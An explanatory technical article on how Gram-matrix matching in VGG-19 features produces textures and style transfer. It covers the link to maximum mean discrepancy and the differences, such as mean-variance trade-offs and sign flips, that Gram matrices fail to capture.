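# What Gram-matrix matching captures in neural texture synthesis and style transfer

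## How does matching Gram matrices produce a texture or transfer a style?

Texture synthesis creates a new image with the same texture as a given one. For example, a photograph of gravel can be used to produce an image of more gravel, with the stones in different places. Style transfer redraws one image, usually a photograph, in the style of another, usually a painting. Since 2015, a family of methods has done both using a convolutional neural network trained to identify objects in photographs. The procedure passes the example image through the network, computes a table of how strongly the network's internal features respond together, and then alters the pixels of a second image until it yields nearly the same table. This table is a Gram matrix, which contains all the inner products among a set of vectors.

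### The network that supplies the features

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small windows of weights that slide across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the values under the window and adds up the products. This gives a grid of responses called a feature map, or channel, with high values wherever the image locally resembles the pattern in the weights. A layer with N filters produces N feature maps, and the N responses at each of the M positions form a feature vector. The next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of maps, so its responses depend on combinations of the simpler patterns detected by the previous layer. After each convolution, a rectifier sets negative responses to zero, and every few layers a pooling step shrinks the maps by replacing each block of 2 × 2 responses with a single value.

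Most work on Gram matrices uses the network VGG-19. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to classify objects into 1,000 categories. It has 16 convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers that turn the features into class scores and that texture synthesis doesn't use. Five pooling layers divide the convolutional layers into blocks, and layers are named by block, so conv4_2 is the second convolutional layer of the fourth block and pool4 is the pooling layer that ends it. All filters are 3 × 3, because two stacked layers of them cover 5 × 5 positions and three cover 7 × 7, with fewer weights and more rectifiers than a single layer of larger filters would have.

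A response's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the field's width for networks whose layers form a single chain. The width starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. A layer's stride is the step by which its window moves, which is one for VGG-19's convolutions and two for its pooling. For VGG-19, this gives the widths below. The position counts assume a 256 × 256 pixel image.

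| Layer | Channels (N) | Positions (M) | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 64 | 65,536 | 3 |
| pool1 | 64 | 16,384 | 6 |
| pool2 | 128 | 4,096 | 16 |
| pool3 | 256 | 1,024 | 52 |
| pool4 | 512 | 256 | 124 |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 256 | 156 |

A response in conv1_1 can detect little more than an edge or a patch of colour, while one in pool4 depends on nearly half the width of such an image.

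### From Julesz's conjecture to a texture model

Landy and Graham begin their review, *Visual Perception of Texture*, with a photograph of zebras. Where one zebra overlaps another, average brightness and colour don't change at the border, and in places black meets black. People still see a continuous outline because the stripes run differently on either side. Texture in this sense is a statistical property of a region. It belongs to the "stuff" in an image rather than the "things", a distinction Landy and Graham take from Adelson and Bergen.

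If texture is statistical, we should be able to list the statistics that matter. A texture model is a list of measurements, each averaged over the whole image, chosen so that any two images that agree on all of them look like the same texture. Because they are averaged, the measurements are stationary, meaning they contain no information about where anything is in the image. Other successful synthesis methods instead copy pixels or whole patches from the example into a new arrangement, which can look excellent but doesn't explain what makes two textures alike.

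The vision researcher Béla Julesz started the search for the list in 1962. Over the following decade, he and his co-workers settled on the proposal that people cannot spontaneously tell two textures apart if their first-order and second-order statistics agree. First-order statistics are the proportions of the various grey levels. Second-order statistics are the proportions of the various pairs of grey levels at the ends of a line segment placed everywhere on the image, measured separately for each length and orientation of the segment. Third-order statistics use triangles instead of segments.

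The conjecture held up in many experiments in the 1970s, but then Julesz's own laboratory produced textures that seemed to refute it. The best known were the "odd" and "even" textures, black-and-white patterns that people can tell apart at a glance even though the random processes generating them have the same third-order statistics on average. By 1981 Julesz had abandoned the conjecture in favor of a theory of local image features, which he called textons.

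Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, later showed that the odd and even processes have the same third-order statistics only on average. Individual samples from them cannot match, because the third-order statistics of a finite image determine it completely, up to a shift. A third-order version of the conjecture is therefore true but useless, since any two images that satisfy its condition are the same picture, up to a shift. The second-order version does fail, but the evidence comes from different textures. Yellott credits Gagalowicz with easily distinguishable pairs whose second-order statistics differ by only about 2 percent. A texture model therefore needs enough measurements to distinguish different textures, but not so many that it can only reproduce its example.

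Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, kept the general form of Julesz's hypothesis but changed the statistics. They hypothesised that there is a set of image functions such that two random processes produce perceptually equivalent samples if every function has the same expected value under both. Their functions apply to the output of a steerable pyramid, a fixed bank of linear filters that splits an image into bands by scale and orientation, much as models of early vision do. With four scales and four orientations, this gives 710 numbers in four groups. The first describes the distribution of grey values. The second correlates filter outputs at neighbouring positions, which captures periodicity. The third correlates the magnitudes of the outputs across positions, orientations and scales; without it, high-contrast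 points no longer line up into edges. The fourth relates the phase of the outputs at adjacent scales; without it, shaded surfaces look flat.

Portilla and Simoncelli chose these groups by trial and error. They synthesised a large library of textures, collected the worst failures, added a statistic for whatever was most visibly missing, and kept a group only if removing it spoiled at least one example. Their algorithm started from white noise, an image of independent random pixel values, and adjusted it step by step until its statistics matched those of the example. They note that a single synthetic image that has the right statistics but looks wrong is nearly conclusive evidence that the list of statistics is incomplete, while successful images only make the list more credible, however many there are.

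### The Gram matrix and the loss

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, retained this scheme and replaced both of its ingredients. VGG-19 took the place of the linear filter bank, and a single kind of statistic took the place of the four hand-picked groups. Write F_ik for the response of channel i at position k of some layer. The Gram matrix of that layer is the N × N table with entries

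G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Each entry G_ij of the Gram matrix is the product of the responses of channels i and j, summed over all positions. The entry is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. A diagonal entry G_ii is the sum of channel i's squared responses.

The Gram matrix depends on which feature vectors occur in a layer, but not on where they occur. Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, with responses (1, 0, 1, 0) in channel A and (1, 0, 0, 1) in channel B. Then G_AA = 2 and G_BB = 2, while G_AB = 1 because both channels are active together only at the first position. Swapping the first and last positions in both channels changes A to (0, 0, 1, 1) and leaves B as (1, 0, 0, 1), but all three entries stay the same. The same is true of any other reordering of the positions, provided that both channels move together. If only B is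 rearranged, to (1, 0, 1, 0), the diagonal entries remain 2 but G_AB rises to 2.

Gatys and colleagues, like most of the literature, loosely call the entries correlations. A correlation coefficient subtracts each channel's mean and divides by the standard deviations, and the Gram matrix does neither. In the original example, both channels have mean 1/2, and G_AB divided by the four positions is 1/4, the product of the means. A and B are therefore uncorrelated in the statistical sense, although their Gram entry is 1. A Gram entry divided by M, the number of positions, equals the covariance of the two channels plus the product of their means, and matching it constrains that sum.

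The loss for one layer compares the matrix G of the example with the matrix Ĝ of the image under construction:

E = 1/(4 N² M²) · Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)²

Dividing by M² turns the sums over positions into averages, and dividing by N² averages over the entries of the table, so that wide layers and large maps do not dominate merely because of their size. The 4 is included because it cancels on differentiation. The Gram loss is the weighted sum of E over the chosen layers, with a weight w for each layer. In the small example, if the original A and B are the target and the new image changes B to (1, 0, 1, 0), only the two off-diagonal entries differ from the target, each by 1, and the loss is 2/256.

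Before synthesizing any images, Gatys and colleagues changed VGG-19 in two ways. They replaced maximum pooling, which keeps the largest response in each 2 × 2 block, with average pooling, because it improved gradient flow and gave slightly cleaner images. They also rescaled the weights so that each filter's mean response over many images and positions is one. Because the network uses rectifiers, this rescaling doesn't change its output as long as the next layer's weights are scaled to compensate. The rescaling matters more for Gram matrices than for recognition because each Gram matrix entry multiplies two responses. A channel ten times stronger than its neighbours would have a diagonal entry a hundred times as large, and squaring the differences in the loss would increase the disparity further.

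### The synthesis loop and its results

The program first passes the example through the network once and stores its Gram matrices. It then creates an image of white noise, passes it through the same network, and computes its Gram matrices and the loss. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input, gives the gradient, or how the loss would change with each pixel. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixel values change. An optimiser called L-BFGS updates the whole image, using the most recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. The program repeats the process with the updated image until the loss is small.

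The gradient explains how noise acquires structure. For channel i at position k of a layer, wherever the response F̂_ik of the new image is positive, the derivative of E is

1/(N² M²) · Σ_j (Ĝ_ij − G_ij) F̂_jk

If channels i and j respond together too strongly in the new image, Ĝ_ij exceeds G_ij, and a gradient descent step weakens channel i only where j is active. If they respond together too weakly, the step strengthens i there. In the small example, the first step would weaken B at the first and third positions, where it coincides with A too often. The formula doesn't depend on the layout of the example image, so the initial noise determines where patterns form, and each new noise image produces a new sample of the texture.

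However, the responses cannot vary independently, because they must all come from one image, in which neighbouring receptive fields overlap and deeper layers build on shallower ones. Shuffling the feature vectors across positions leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, but usually no image produces the shuffled arrangement. This is why matching a statistic that contains no positions can still yield coherent bark or pebbles. Each feature vector captures some of the spatial order within its receptive field, and the overlaps between fields make adjacent patches fit together.

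Gatys and colleagues showed how much each depth contributes by giving weight 1 to every layer up to a chosen one and 0 to the layers above it, then moving the chosen layer deeper. Matching conv1_1 alone gave images with little structure, close to noise that shares the example's spectrum (the strength of its fluctuations at each spatial frequency). This is roughly what one would expect, because the filters there are linear apart from the rectifier, and averaged products of linear filter outputs depend only on how pairs of nearby pixels covary, which is the kind of information a spectrum holds. Adding pool1, pool2 and pool3 extended the match to larger structures. With all layers up to pool4, the results for natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and adding layers above pool4 brought no further improvement.

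Gatys and colleagues took three of their source textures from Portilla and Simoncelli and printed the earlier syntheses alongside their own. The network's versions look clearly better, but the full model up to pool4 matches about 852,000 numbers, compared with 710 for Portilla and Simoncelli's model. Gatys and colleagues judged their results "almost indistinguishable" from the originals by inspecting a modest set of examples themselves, without an experiment on observers. They also report failures on very regular structures such as brick walls.

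The fourth source image was an ordinary photograph with no uniform texture. Synthesis scattered recognisable fragments of it across the output. As deeper layers were added to the loss, the fragments became larger, in line with the layers' larger receptive fields.

Gram matrices can retain some information about position. In Gatys and colleagues' results, a yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source image repeatedly appeared near the same corner of the synthesised textures, which a purely stationary description should prevent. They traced this to some channels from conv3_1 onwards that respond strongly only along the image borders, probably because VGG-19 pads its maps with zeros before each convolution. Such a channel in effect marks the border, so its products with other channels record which features lie near the border.

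The method has changed little in a decade. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) still start from noise and use L-BFGS, but they divide by M where the original method divides by M². In VGG-19, the maps of the first block have 256 times as many positions as those of the fifth, so this change alone increases the first block's weight relative to the fifth by a factor of 256. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) takes its features from a variant of VGG-19 with normalisation layers and runs 30,000 steps of Adam, a simpler optimiser common in training networks. The stated reason for that choice is to control quality, so that a synthetic texture keeps the character of its source without resembling it too closely. The result therefore depends on how far the optimiser runs as well as on the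 statistic.

### From texture to style transfer

A year after the texture model, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it to repaint photographs. They treated a painting's style as a texture and looked for an image that had the painting's Gram matrices but still showed the photograph's scene. To preserve the scene, they used the network's responses to the photograph, whereas earlier texture transfer methods had used simple properties such as local brightness or edge direction.

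This requires a loss that does keep track of position. With P_ik for the photograph's responses in one layer and F_ik for those of the new image, the content loss is

½ Σ_ik (F_ik − P_ik)²

Swapping the first and last positions in the two-channel example left the Gram matrix unchanged, but the content loss between the two arrangements is 1 because channel A differs at two positions. Style transfer first resizes the painting to the photograph's dimensions. Then, as before, it starts from white noise and uses L-BFGS, this time to minimise α times the content loss plus β times the Gram loss.

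Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram loss on the first convolutional layer of each block, conv1_1 to conv5_1, with weight 1/5 each. They computed the content loss on conv4_2 alone, and the method works because this layer is deep. When they reconstructed a photograph from its responses in one layer, the shallow layers recovered the pixels almost perfectly, while the deep ones preserved the objects and their arrangement but lost the fine detail. A content loss at conv2_2, where the receptive field is 14 pixels wide, therefore preserves most of the photograph, and the painting's texture looks laid over it. At conv4_2, where the field is 84 pixels wide, much of the detail is free to change, so the edges and colours of the houses can match the painting while the houses stay where they are.

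The main demonstration combined a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen with paintings by Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The ratio of content weight to style weight, α/β, ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³ depending on the painting. For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, the content loss adds up about two million squared differences with no normalising factor, whereas the Gram loss is already an average, so the ratio does not measure how much style counts relative to content. Only changes in the ratio are informative. At 10⁻⁴ the result is a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph, and at 10⁻¹ the photograph is clearly visible and only lightly stylised.

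Usually no image satisfies both terms exactly, as Gatys and colleagues acknowledge, so every result is a compromise, with the balance between the terms chosen by eye. The starting image matters less. Starting from the photograph or the painting biases the result slightly towards that image's layout, but only starting from noise gives a new version on each run. An image of 512 × 512 pixels could take up to an hour on a graphics processor of the time. The method worked best with paintings. When Gatys and colleagues gave a daytime view of London the look of New York at night, the colours and lighting carried over well, but the result was not fully photorealistic. The output can contain low-level noise that resembles the network's filters, which is easy to overlook among brushstrokes but more noticeable when both sources are photographs.

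## In what sense is Gram matching a comparison of feature distributions?

A Gram matrix depends on the feature vectors a layer produces for an image, but not on their positions. Without their positions, these vectors form the layer's feature distribution for that image. For a 256 × 256 image, conv4_1 produces 1,024 feature vectors of 512 numbers each, which form a cloud of points in 512-dimensional space. Matching Gram matrices makes the clouds of two images agree in some respect. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li et al., 2017) identifies it by proving that a layer's Gram loss equals, up to a constant factor, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that statisticians already used to compare sets of samples. The paper also concludes that an image's style is its feature distribution, which is a much broader claim than the proof supports.

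### Maximum mean discrepancy and kernels

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) presents MMD as a tool for the two-sample problem, which is to decide whether two sets of measurements came from the same distribution. One of its examples is gene-activity data on the same tissue from two laboratories, which researchers may want to pool if the distributions agree.

The obvious check is to compare the two averages. It fails for the sets {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, which both average to zero. Comparing the average squares as well settles this case, because they are 1 and 9. MMD generalises the trick. Choose a mapping φ that turns each sample x into a list of numbers φ(x), average the lists over each set, and measure the distance between the two averages. For sets x_1, …, x_M and y_1, …, y_M,

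MMD² = ‖ (1/M) Σ_k φ(x_k) − (1/M) Σ_k φ(y_k) ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If φ(x) is x itself, MMD is the distance between the ordinary means. If φ(x) is the pair (x, x²), it also includes the difference between the mean squares.

A kernel is the inner product of two mapped samples, K(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y). Multiplying out the squared distance leaves nothing but such inner products:

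MMD² = mean of K(x, x′) + mean of K(y, y′) − 2 × mean of K(x, y)

Here x and x′ run over all pairs from one set, y and y′ over all pairs from the other, and the last mean runs over all pairs with one member from each. If we treat the kernel as a measure of similarity, MMD² is large when samples resemble their own set more than the other set. We can evaluate the formula without computing φ, which helps when φ is very long. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is close to 1 when x and y are much closer together than σ and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It corresponds to an infinitely long φ, but we can still compute each value directly from this expression.

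Gretton and colleagues start from an equivalent definition. Each kernel has an associated class of functions, and MMD is the largest difference between a function's average on one set and its average on the other, over all functions in the class. They call the function that attains this maximum the witness function. A difference between two distributions therefore affects MMD only if some function in the class has different averages on them.

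### From the Gram loss to MMD

To apply this to images, Li and colleagues treat the feature vector at each position as one sample. The vector at position k is f_k in the example image and f̂_k in the image being generated. The Gram loss E of one layer is the sum of (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² over all pairs of channels, divided by 4N²M².

Expanding the square gives G_ij² + Ĝ_ij² − 2 G_ij Ĝ_ij. Take G_ij² first. The entry G_ij is a sum over positions, so its square is a sum over pairs of positions, k and l:

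Σ_ij G_ij² = Σ_ij Σ_kl F_ik F_jk F_il F_jl

These are finite sums, so their order doesn't matter. Moving the positions to the outside and grouping the factors by channel gives

Σ_kl (Σ_i F_ik F_il)(Σ_j F_jk F_jl) = Σ_kl (f_k · f_l)²

because both brackets are the inner product of the same two feature vectors. A sum over pairs of channels has become a sum over pairs of positions. The same steps turn Σ_ij Ĝ_ij² into Σ_kl (f̂_k · f̂_l)² and Σ_ij G_ij Ĝ_ij into Σ_kl (f_k · f̂_l)². Putting them together,

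E = 1/(4N²) · [ (1/M²) Σ_kl (f_k · f_l)² + (1/M²) Σ_kl (f̂_k · f̂_l)² − (2/M²) Σ_kl (f_k · f̂_l)² ]

The square bracket is MMD² with the quadratic kernel K(x, y) = (x · y)², so E = MMD²/(4N²).

The equivalence between the Gram loss and MMD² can be checked by hand for a layer with one channel and two positions. Suppose the responses are {1, 2} in the example and {0, 1} in the new image. The Gram entries are 1 + 4 = 5 and 0 + 1 = 1, so with N = 1 and M = 2 the loss is (5 − 1)²/16 = 1. With the kernel (xy)², the four pairs within {1, 2} give 1, 4, 4 and 16, with mean 6.25. The pairs within {0, 1} give 0, 0, 0 and 1, with mean 0.25. The pairs across the two sets give 0, 1, 0 and 4, with mean 1.25. MMD² is 6.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 1.25 = 4, and dividing it by 4N² = 4 gives 1, the same as the Gram loss.

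The two-channel case from the previous section also tests the swap between channels and positions, which the one-channel check does not. Its Gram loss was 2/256. The kernel averages over its four positions are 10/16 within the example image, 16/16 within the new image and 12/16 across the two. These give MMD² = 2/16, and dividing by 4N² = 16 gives 2/256 again.

A shorter derivation starts from (x · y)² = Σ_ij x_i x_j y_i y_j, which shows that the mapping φ behind the quadratic kernel lists every product of two entries of x. Huang and Gupta (2020), in *Style is a Distribution of Features*, write this list as the squares of the entries and √2 times each product of two different entries. The average of x_i x_j over all positions is G_ij/M, so the Gram matrix divided by M is the average of φ, and the Gram loss compares two such averages. This also works for images of different sizes, provided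 that each Gram matrix is divided by its own number of positions.

The kernel form is impractical for computing the loss. In conv1_1 of a 256 × 256 image, each of the three averages would run over about 4.3 billion pairs of positions, whereas the Gram matrix has 64 × 64 entries. Computing the loss from Gram matrices takes roughly a thousandth of the multiplications.

The kernel view helps explain the gradient that drives synthesis. The quadratic kernel's functions are weighted sums of products, Σ_ij a_ij x_i x_j, and the witness function has weights proportional to Ĝ_ij − G_ij. The gradient of the Gram loss at a position is proportional to the gradient of this function at the feature vector there. Gradient descent on the loss therefore pushes every feature vector in a layer down the same quadratic surface, which changes as the Gram matrices get closer.

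The match with MMD is looser statistically. The theory of the two-sample test assumes independent samples, but neighbouring feature vectors share pixels, and Huang and Gupta note that changing one pixel changes several of them. The sums also include pairs in which a position is paired with itself. Gretton and colleagues call this version biased, because as an estimate from samples it tends to be too high. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) mistakenly describes the Gram loss as an unbiased estimate. The biased version is the right one for matching images because it is zero when a set is compared with itself, whereas the unbiased formula gives −4.5 for {1, 2} against {1, 2}. The Gram loss is best understood as an exact distance between two finite collections of vectors, without a hypothesis test.

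### The link to domain adaptation

MMD was already familiar in machine learning from domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled data from one source must work on unlabelled data from another. A classifier trained on studio photographs may have to recognise the same objects in phone snapshots. A common remedy is to train the network so that its features have similar distributions in both domains, often with MMD as the measure of the gap. Li and colleagues describe style transfer as a special case in which each image is a domain. The samples are then positions within an image instead of whole images, so the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, with 14 × 14 positions at the network's standard input size, supplies 196 of them. Style transfer also keeps the network fixed and changes the pixels, whereas domain adaptation usually changes the network. The analogy has been a useful source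 of losses. Li and colleagues took one from their own earlier work on domain adaptation, and Kalischek and colleagues later borrowed another from the same field. The analogy is less helpful for judging results, because style transfer has no score comparable to the number of correct labels on the new domain.

### Replacing the quadratic kernel

If the Gram loss is one MMD among many, other kernels should transfer style too. Li and colleagues tested this with four style losses:

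| Style loss | What it compares in each layer |
|---|---|
| Linear kernel, x · y | The mean of each channel |
| Quadratic kernel, (x · y)² | The Gram matrix |
| Gaussian kernel | The whole feature distribution, at a resolution set by σ |
| Channel statistics | The mean and standard deviation of each channel |

The loss on channel statistics, which is not an MMD, sums the squared differences in mean and standard deviation over the channels and divides by N. In their work on domain adaptation, Li and colleagues had found that the means and variances in a network's batch normalisation layers, which standardise each channel during training, differ characteristically between domains. Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) sets the same two statistics directly instead of matching them through a loss.

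Li and colleagues used the same network, content layers and style layers as Gatys and colleagues' style transfer, also started from a random image, and gave each style layer a weight of 1. They stopped each run when the relative change between iterations fell below 0.5 percent, or after 1,000 iterations. For the Gaussian kernel, they estimated MMD from M sampled pairs per layer instead of all M², and set σ² to the mean squared distance between the sampled vectors. They report that the choice of σ had little effect on how the images looked.

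The four losses have very different scales, so equal weights would not have made a fair comparison. Li and colleagues fixed the content weight at 1 and chose a base style weight by hand for each loss, so that the style and content gradients on the image had the same order of magnitude. They multiplied this base weight by a balance factor γ and varied γ from 0.1 to 10. Because the gradients were matched only to an order of magnitude, some differences between methods at a given γ may come from the weighting.

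Without the content loss, the four methods reconstructed a painting's texture in visibly different ways. All four gave coarser textures as deeper layers were added to the loss, as in Gatys and colleagues' syntheses. In the deep layers, the linear kernel produced textures of thick strokes, while the quadratic kernel produced finer-grained ones. With the content loss, all four transferred the style acceptably in Li and colleagues' judgement, and the linear kernel gave comparable results with less computation. They concluded that style transfer does not need the second-order products in the Gram matrix.

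The differences between the methods grew with γ, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that each loss captures a different aspect of style. Comparing the methods at low γ is therefore a weak test, because the content loss they share fixes most of the image and the style losses can change little. The side-by-side comparisons used γ = 2 for three pairs of images and γ = 5 for three others. Li and colleagues also combined two losses at a time, pairing the quadratic kernel with channel statistics and the linear kernel with the Gaussian kernel. Shifting the weight from one loss to the other blended the two styles smoothly.

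All of this evidence is visual. Li and colleagues printed a few images and described them, without a user study or a numerical measure of quality. The images show that several different statistics can produce a recognisable stylisation. The claim that the results are "comparable" is harder to assess, because only Li and colleagues, who proposed the methods, judged them.

### Does a zero loss mean equal distributions?

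Li and colleagues justify MMD as a measure of difference by stating that it is zero if and only if the two distributions are the same. Equal distributions have equal averages of φ for any φ, so a nonzero Gram loss proves that two feature distributions differ. Whether zero MMD implies equal distributions depends on the kernel. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, define a kernel as characteristic if it does. The condition is still standard, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) includes it when introducing MMD as a metric.

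Kalischek and colleagues point out that the quadratic kernel is not characteristic. Gretton and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite for MMD, had already warned that a degree-two polynomial kernel cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (roughly, how heavy the tails are). Raising the degree doesn't fix this. According to *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the field, a polynomial kernel of degree p retains the moments of a distribution up to order p, and no polynomial kernel is characteristic on the space of all real vectors, though the Gaussian kernel is.

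Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out what the related kernel (1 + x · y)² compares. Its MMD² is twice the squared distance between the means plus the squared difference between the tables of second moments, which here are the Gram matrices divided by M. Removing the 1 gives the kernel behind the Gram loss and leaves only the second-moment term. In the one-channel example, where the means are 1.5 and 0.5, MMD² is 6 with the 1 and 4 without it. The Gram loss's kernel is therefore weaker than (1 + x · y)², which is itself not characteristic.

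Suppose two images have the same number of positions, M, and their feature vectors at one layer form the columns of the N × M matrices F and F̂. The two Gram matrices are equal exactly when F̂ = FQ for some M × M orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation or reflection that mixes the positions. The feature distributions are equal only when F̂ has the same columns as F, possibly in a different order. Reorderings are a tiny subset of the rotations and reflections, so there are many more ways to match the Gram matrix than to match the distribution. In the one-channel example {1, 2}, any two responses whose squares add up to 5 match the Gram matrix. Real features have less freedom because rectified responses cannot be negative and all of them must come from a single image, but the algebra doesn't determine how much freedom is left.

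The original inference could still be defended for a restricted family of distributions. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* notes that a kernel can be characteristic for such a family even if it is not characteristic in general. For example, the quadratic kernel separates all normal distributions with mean zero, because their covariances determine them completely. If feature distributions belonged to a suitable family, zero Gram loss would imply that they are equal. Kalischek and colleagues think it highly unlikely that second moments are enough to describe deep features, and say there is no evidence that the features are even approximately normal. Rectified features cannot follow a normal distribution with mean zero, since half of its values would be negative. Some other suitable family is conceivable, but nobody in this exchange has proposed one.

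### The identity and the interpretation

The equation E = MMD²/(4N²) holds for any two tables of numbers with N rows and M columns, including features from a network with random weights and raw pixels with red, green and blue as the three channels. It therefore cannot be evidence about style or VGG-19. To conclude that style is the feature distribution, we must also assume that matching the second moments brings the whole distributions close together, and that people respond to the feature distribution when they see two pictures as alike in style.

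For both additions, Li and colleagues rely on their experiments, which they say demonstrate that the interpretation is correct. The results fit at least as well with a weaker reading, that good stylisation requires only some summary statistics of the distributions to agree. The linear kernel matches only the mean of each channel, which gives 1,472 numbers over the five layers, compared with about 306,000 distinct Gram entries. Two feature distributions with equal means can differ in almost every other way, so if matching the means alone gives a comparable stylisation, the full distributions do not have to agree.

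The Gaussian kernel is the only characteristic kernel of the three, so it could have provided a more informative test. If matching the full distribution mattered, the Gaussian images should look closer to the painting than the others, but Li and colleagues report no such advantage. However, their test was not very sensitive. It used a random sample of the pairs and a single width σ. With σ² equal to the mean squared distance, the kernel still has the value 0.61 at that distance, so it responds mainly to broad differences between the distributions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that even with a characteristic kernel, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero if they differ only in sufficiently fine detail. A low Gaussian loss therefore does not guarantee that an optimiser has matched the distributions in practice.

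Later work has mostly kept the view that style is a distribution of features, and has criticized the Gram matrix for capturing too little of that distribution. Huang and Gupta define style as the distribution of features and argue that second-order statistics cannot fully extract it. Kalischek and colleagues also treat style as a feature distribution, and fault earlier losses for aligning the distributions only in part. Defining style this way cannot be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the images look as they do. Treated as a hypothesis, the same statement implies that losses which compare more of the distribution should reproduce a style more faithfully, and the linear kernel's results count mildly against this.

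## Which differences does a Gram matrix miss, and do fuller comparisons work better?

Two images can have equal Gram matrices but clearly different feature distributions. The simplest difference, which involves only the mean and variance of each channel, also causes the most visible trouble.

### How mean and variance trade off

A Gram entry divided by M, as noted earlier, is a covariance plus a product of means. For the whole matrix, write μ for the column of the N channel means and Σ for the N × N covariance matrix, which has the channel variances on its diagonal. Then

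G/M = Σ + μμᵀ

where μμᵀ is the table with entries μ_i μ_j. For a single channel with standard deviation σ, this becomes G/M = σ² + μ². The Gram loss compares only the sum, so a lower mean can make up for a higher variance, or the reverse.

Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, give a minimal example of a difference that a Gram matrix misses. One feature map has the value 1/√2, about 0.71, at every position. Another is 0 at half of the positions and 1 at the other half. Viewed as images, the first is plain grey and the second is pure black and white. The first has mean 0.71 and standard deviation 0, and the second has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/2, but both have second moment 1/2, so the Gram loss between them is zero.

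A small change in a channel's mean can offset a large change in its variance, leaving the second moment unchanged. For example, a channel with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a second moment of 101. If the mean falls by half a percent, to 9.95, and the variance nearly doubles, from 1 to almost 2, the second moment is still 101. Channels that respond to overall brightness may behave like this, since their mean is large compared with their spread.

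Real layers have many channels with correlated responses, which could in principle remove the freedom to change the variances while keeping the Gram matrix the same. Risser and colleagues tested this by transforming each feature vector x of the example into Ax + b, where A is an m × m matrix and m is the number of channels. A and b contain m(m + 1) unknowns. Keeping the Gram matrix the same gives m(m + 1)/2 equations, because the matrix is symmetric, and setting each channel's variance to a chosen new value gives m more, for a total of m(m + 3)/2. With 64 channels, there are 4,160 unknowns and 2,144 equations. Formulas for the solution ran to several pages even for two channels, so Risser and colleagues drew random means, covariances and target variances and solved the equations numerically. They tried every m from 1 to 16, then 32 and 64, and found solutions in every case. This presumably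 means every value of m rather than every random draw, because a variance cannot exceed the channel's second moment.

The count makes the freedom look larger than it is. There are m(m − 1)/2 more unknowns than equations, which is the number of parameters that specify a rotation in m dimensions. These extra unknowns only rotate the standardised features, which leaves their means and covariances unchanged. The Gram matrix and the means together determine the covariances, which equal G/M − μμᵀ. The means and covariances therefore have only one free number per channel. In a layer with 64 channels, that is 64 free numbers, compared with 2,080 fixed by the Gram matrix.

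### Drifting brightness and contrast

Risser and colleagues blame this freedom for a fault in Gram-based synthesis. Brightness and contrast vary across a large synthesised texture although the example is uniform. An average over positions allows this, since a region with too much contrast can compensate for one with too little. The fault grows with output size and can also develop as the optimiser keeps running. Risser and colleagues point out that papers on neural synthesis usually show outputs about as large as the example, where the fault is subtle and careful tuning can partly hide it. When they tuned the parameters by hand for one bad case, the result looked pleasing but still had ghosting, faint blends of features that should be separate.

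The argument assumes that some image can produce the altered features. Risser and colleagues state that they assume this for simplicity, but an actual image has to satisfy the Gram matrices of several layers at once, which may rule out many of the trades between mean and variance. Matching covariance matrices instead of Gram matrices fixes the variances and leaves the means free. *Multispectral Texture Synthesis using RGB Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports that covariance matrices have also performed well in texture synthesis. This suggests, indirectly, that free means do little harm by themselves and that the loose variances are the larger problem.

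### Sign flips and three-way combinations

The products in a Gram matrix also stay the same if we reverse the sign of every response at a position, and we can do this at some positions and not others. Huang and Gupta illustrate this with two distributions in n dimensions, one concentrated at the point (1, …, 1) and the other at (−1, …, −1). The two distributions have equal Gram matrices, although the points are 2√n apart. In a layer of purely linear filters, reversing the local contrast reverses the signs, so the Gram matrix would be the same for light lines on a dark background and dark lines on a light one.

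Rectified responses are never negative, so their signs cannot flip in the usual setup with VGG-19. Sign flips can happen in networks with batch normalisation if we read the features before the rectifier. Huang and Gupta report that Gatys and colleagues' style transfer works significantly worse on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation. They believe a major reason is that normalisation centres the features around zero, which makes the features of the painting and the new image more likely to end up on opposite sides of the origin. The two networks also differ in other ways, such as the scale of the features in each layer, so the poor results don't establish that sign flips are the cause.

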